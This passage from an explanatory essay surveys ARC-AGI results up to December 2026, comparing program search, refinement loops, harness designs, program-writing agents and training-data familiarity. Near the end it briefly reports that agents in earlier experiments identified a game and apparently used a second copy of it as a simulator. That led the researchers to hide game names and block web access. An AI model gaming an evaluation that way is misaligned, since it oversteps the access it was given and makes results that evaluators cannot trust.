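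In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger (2026) apply the same preference without a neural network. Their system, AlexNot, uses an evolutionary search to find programs that compress a puzzle's grids. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles in about 30 seconds of processor time each. That score probably overstates the system's ability, because designers can study the public puzzles. Combined with NVARC's network, AlexNot reached 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard, compared with NVARC's winning score of 24.03% the year before. Li and colleagues saw a similar gain when they combined a model that writes programs with one that predicts grids directly.

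Both systems prefer short descriptions, and both solve some puzzles, although one expresses its hypotheses as network weights and the other as code. This supports the view that the preference matters more than the form of the hypothesis. However, both systems score low and also depend on what their designers knew about the puzzles.

### Programs in code, in English and in weights

Chollet and colleagues describe most of the successful systems of 2025 as refinement loops, which repeatedly change a candidate solution and use feedback, often from the puzzle's examples, to decide what to change next. The candidate may be a Python program or instructions in English. In test-time training, it is the network's weights, which Chollet and colleagues also call a program.

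Two entries on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* suggest that it may matter little whether a system writes its solutions in Python or English. Eric Pang's system evolved Python programs and scored 26.0% on ARC-AGI-2. Jeremy Berman, who had also evolved Python programs in an earlier system, switched to English instructions and scored 29.4%. But Berman's run cost $3,648 and Pang's $476, and the two systems searched in different ways, so the 3.4-point gap cannot be attributed to the use of English.

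The company Poetiq used a refinement loop to raise Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% without changing the model. But the cost per puzzle also rose about 38-fold, from $0.81 to $31.

Counting network weights and English instructions as programs makes it harder to test whether ARC requires programs. If every system that solves a puzzle counts as having found a program, no result could count against the claim that ARC requires one. The claim that networks only interpolate has the same weakness. Researchers can test the narrower question of whether a system does better when it has to write its rule as code that a computer can run.

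### The 2026 winners

ARC Prize announced the 2026 results on December 4. Four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Yi-Chia Chen, who competed under the name Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs came second. All the winning systems are open source and can run offline, so they do not need access to a commercial model.

We cannot tell from the scores alone whether explicit programs were responsible. Faisal attributes the year's progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation" but does not connect either method to a particular winner. Test-time training won in both 2024 and 2025, so at least some of the four winners may have used it, but this is only a guess. The jump from 24% to 91% is therefore strong evidence that machines can solve such puzzles, but so far it is no evidence about which kind of hypothesis they need.

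Model size was not the main obstacle either. A model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. NVARC scored lower the year before with a model about fifty times larger, though on a different set of puzzles.

### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation introduced ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the static puzzles with games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player has to work out, without instructions, what each action does and what counts as winning, and then complete a series of increasingly difficult levels.

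The designers used a version of description length to check that the games were different enough. They tested whether one program that solved two games could be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games probably shared too much logic.

The score for a completed level is

(human actions / model's actions)²

with a cap slightly above 1. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels count for nothing. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for that level. The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. People who need more actions, or who leave levels unfinished, lose points in the same way, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

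The best model scored 0.50% when the games came out. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays from two later models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Rodionov (2026) recounts in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* that in some replays a model noticed what an action did but failed to form a correct general rule from it. In others, it finished an early level without learning a rule that carried over to later ones. Like a spurious program, the model's idea of the game fitted what it had seen and failed on new cases.

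### Memory between moves

A model plays these games through a harness, the software that passes it each new grid and controls what it can remember and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's standard harness is deliberately plain and provides no tools. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argues that this harness had hidden much of what the company's models could do.

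The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, keeping only the moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed both settings for its model GPT-5.6 Sol, so that the harness kept the reasoning and summarised the history when it grew too long. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its own model, but it is plausible that these changes caused the improvement, since a model without its earlier reasoning has to work out the game again at each move.

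ARC Prize has since reported scores for both kinds of harness. It calls the one that retains reasoning a provider adapter.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The first row comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) and the other two from Faisal. The model is the same within each row, but the scores for GPT-6 Astra are its best at any level of reasoning effort. With the standard harness, raising the effort from medium to maximum increased its score from 38.6% to 62.7%. With the adapter, it scored between 98% and 100% at every level from medium up. Longer reasoning on each move apparently made up for some of the lost memory.

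Changing the model mattered at least as much as changing the harness, although Constantin (2026) credits the harness in the title *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. With ARC Prize's own harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the games held back from the public and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. With their reasoning retained, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games and Astra scored 99.9% on the held-back ones, which are harder.

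### Writing the rules as a program

Other harnesses have models write the rules of a game as a program. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents one called Schema. The model first decides which parts of the grid are objects and what it needs to track. It then writes a program that predicts how each action changes them and tests the program against the moves made so far. When the program correctly predicts the results of those moves, the model uses it to plan ahead without making real moves.

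Schema scored 98.98% on the public games with two Claude models and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Zeng and colleagues reported these scores themselves. When a game scored below 80, they replayed it with a stronger model or more reasoning effort and kept the higher score, which helped raise the results. The models' weights didn't change during play, but the 98.98% combines results from two models, so it doesn't compare one model with and without the program.

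The community leaderboard is also inconclusive. Among systems that build some kind of executable model of the game, scores on the public set range from 19.8% to 100%. These systems used different language models, prompts and budgets, and nearly all the scores are self-reported.

In a more careful comparison, Rodionov gave the same coding agent four sets of instructions. Each version played the 25 public games once with each of two language models at two levels of reasoning effort. The first version kept a description of the game in ordinary text. The second also had to maintain a program that simulates the game. The third received regular prompts to simplify that program by replacing special cases with shared rules. The fourth also had to check that its program reproduced every cell of every earlier frame, and got templates and checking tools to help.

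| Model and reasoning effort | Text only | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Requiring a program by itself lowered the score in three of the four settings, including both with the stronger model. Prompts to simplify then raised the score in every setting except the weakest, where Rodionov suspects that repeated rewriting disrupted models that had not yet understood the game. This is modest evidence for preferring simple hypotheses, although the prompts did not include any measure of length.

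Most of these differences are small compared with how much luck in a single game can change the average. The fourth version scored 4.76 on one game with GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, but between 48 and 100 on the same game in the other three settings. A drop from 100 to 5 on one game lowers the average of 25 games by almost four points. The fourth version came first in all four settings, which is stronger evidence that it is better. If all four versions were equally good, this would happen by chance only once in 256 times. But it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens as the text version, weighted by price, and the templates may have helped as much as the checking.

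All four versions could run Python. The text version did not have to keep a program, but it could write short scripts when needed, so the experiment does not show that a model can do without code. An agent from Strands Agents, a toolkit for building such systems, reportedly scored 99.95% on 25 games and wrote 734 scripts, about 29 per game. It kept a log of its past moves and retrieved only the relevant parts. In the research behind that design, Schema and a similar harness used 4.2 to 5.8 times as many billed tokens as an agent that searched a log, with comparable scores.

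### One model in five harnesses

GPT-5.6 Sol has played the same 25 public games in enough different ways to separate some of these influences.

| Set-up | Score |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's standard harness | 13.3% |
| Reasoning retained and long histories summarised (OpenAI) | 38.3% |
| Coding agent that keeps its account of the game in text (Rodionov) | 96.0% |
| Coding agent that keeps, simplifies and checks a program (Rodionov) | 98.8% |
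| Schema, with weak games replayed at higher effort (Zeng and colleagues) | 95.4% |

The largest gain, from 38% to 96%, came before the model was required to write a program of the game. Between these two rows, the model gained Python, files that lasted throughout a game, instructions to keep a written account of the rules, and extra prompts after repeated failures. Rodionov also allowed up to 1,500 actions on a level, whereas ARC Prize's official runs stop at five times the number of actions a human needs. Any of these changes could have contributed, and no run in the table tests the effect of being able to run code separately from the others.

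Requiring the agent to keep and check a program raised its score by less than three points over the text version at maximum effort. At the next effort setting down, it raised the score by almost seven points, from 92.3% to 99.0%, and let the agent finish five levels that the text version had left unsolved. Explicit programs therefore seem to help most when a model is close to its limits.

Memory alone was not enough for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it nearly was for GPT-6 Astra, which completed almost everything at human efficiency once it could keep its reasoning. ARC Prize gives models no tools, though a company's system could use some without ARC Prize seeing them. Astra's result counts against the claim that solving such games requires a separate program that a computer runs.

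Astra's notes to itself nevertheless looked rather like a program. ARC Prize found that, without being told to, it turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, expressed their mechanics as logical rules, and invented a shorthand to track the state of the game and plan its moves. Chollet could cite the explicit rules as evidence for his view, but a defender of networks could reply that a network wrote and applied them. The shorthand doesn't show how the weights produced it, so it can't settle whether Furman's hypothesis about what gradient descent builds inside a network is correct.

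### Familiarity with the format

Prior training on similar puzzles might explain some of these gains. A private test set stops a model from memorising the answers, but a developer can still train the model on many puzzles like those in the test. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple way to do this. A model generates new puzzles in the ARC style and solves them, a checker discards the wrong solutions, and the model trains on the reasoning behind the correct ones. After millions of rounds, a new puzzle will probably closely resemble some of the earlier ones, so the model hardly needs to work out an unfamiliar rule.

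ARC Prize suspects that something like this has happened with the first two collections, intentionally or not. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". These are the correct ARC colours for those numbers, but the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC or colours. The model had evidently seen a good deal of ARC material in training. ARC Prize believes that such familiarity raises scores but does not know by how much.

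ARC Prize calls this a new form of overfitting, but interpolation between puzzles is a better description because these models succeed on new ARC puzzles. The weakness would appear only on puzzles of a different kind, which is one reason the Foundation made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones.

Results on the public games are the most vulnerable to memorisation. The Foundation released a harness that scores 100% on them by replaying recorded human moves, the equivalent of the memorised list of multiples of 3. GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public games and may have been trained on material about them. Rodionov hid the games' names and blocked web access after agents in his earlier experiments identified a game and apparently used a second copy of one as a simulator. A model could still recognise a game from its appearance.

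A model's training is the same whichever harness it runs in, so familiarity alone cannot explain why it does much better in one than in another. Familiarity could explain part of the improvement from one model to the next. A harness can also overfit to particular games. The Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using only three public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored 0.0% with and without it.

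GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% is harder to dismiss because it comes from games that the Foundation has not published. However, these games pass through the companies' servers during testing, which creates a small risk of leaks, and a company could also train its models on similar games it made itself. The competition uses another 55 games that the Foundation guards more closely. Tufa Labs won the competition with 72.56%, using a system that can run offline. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.
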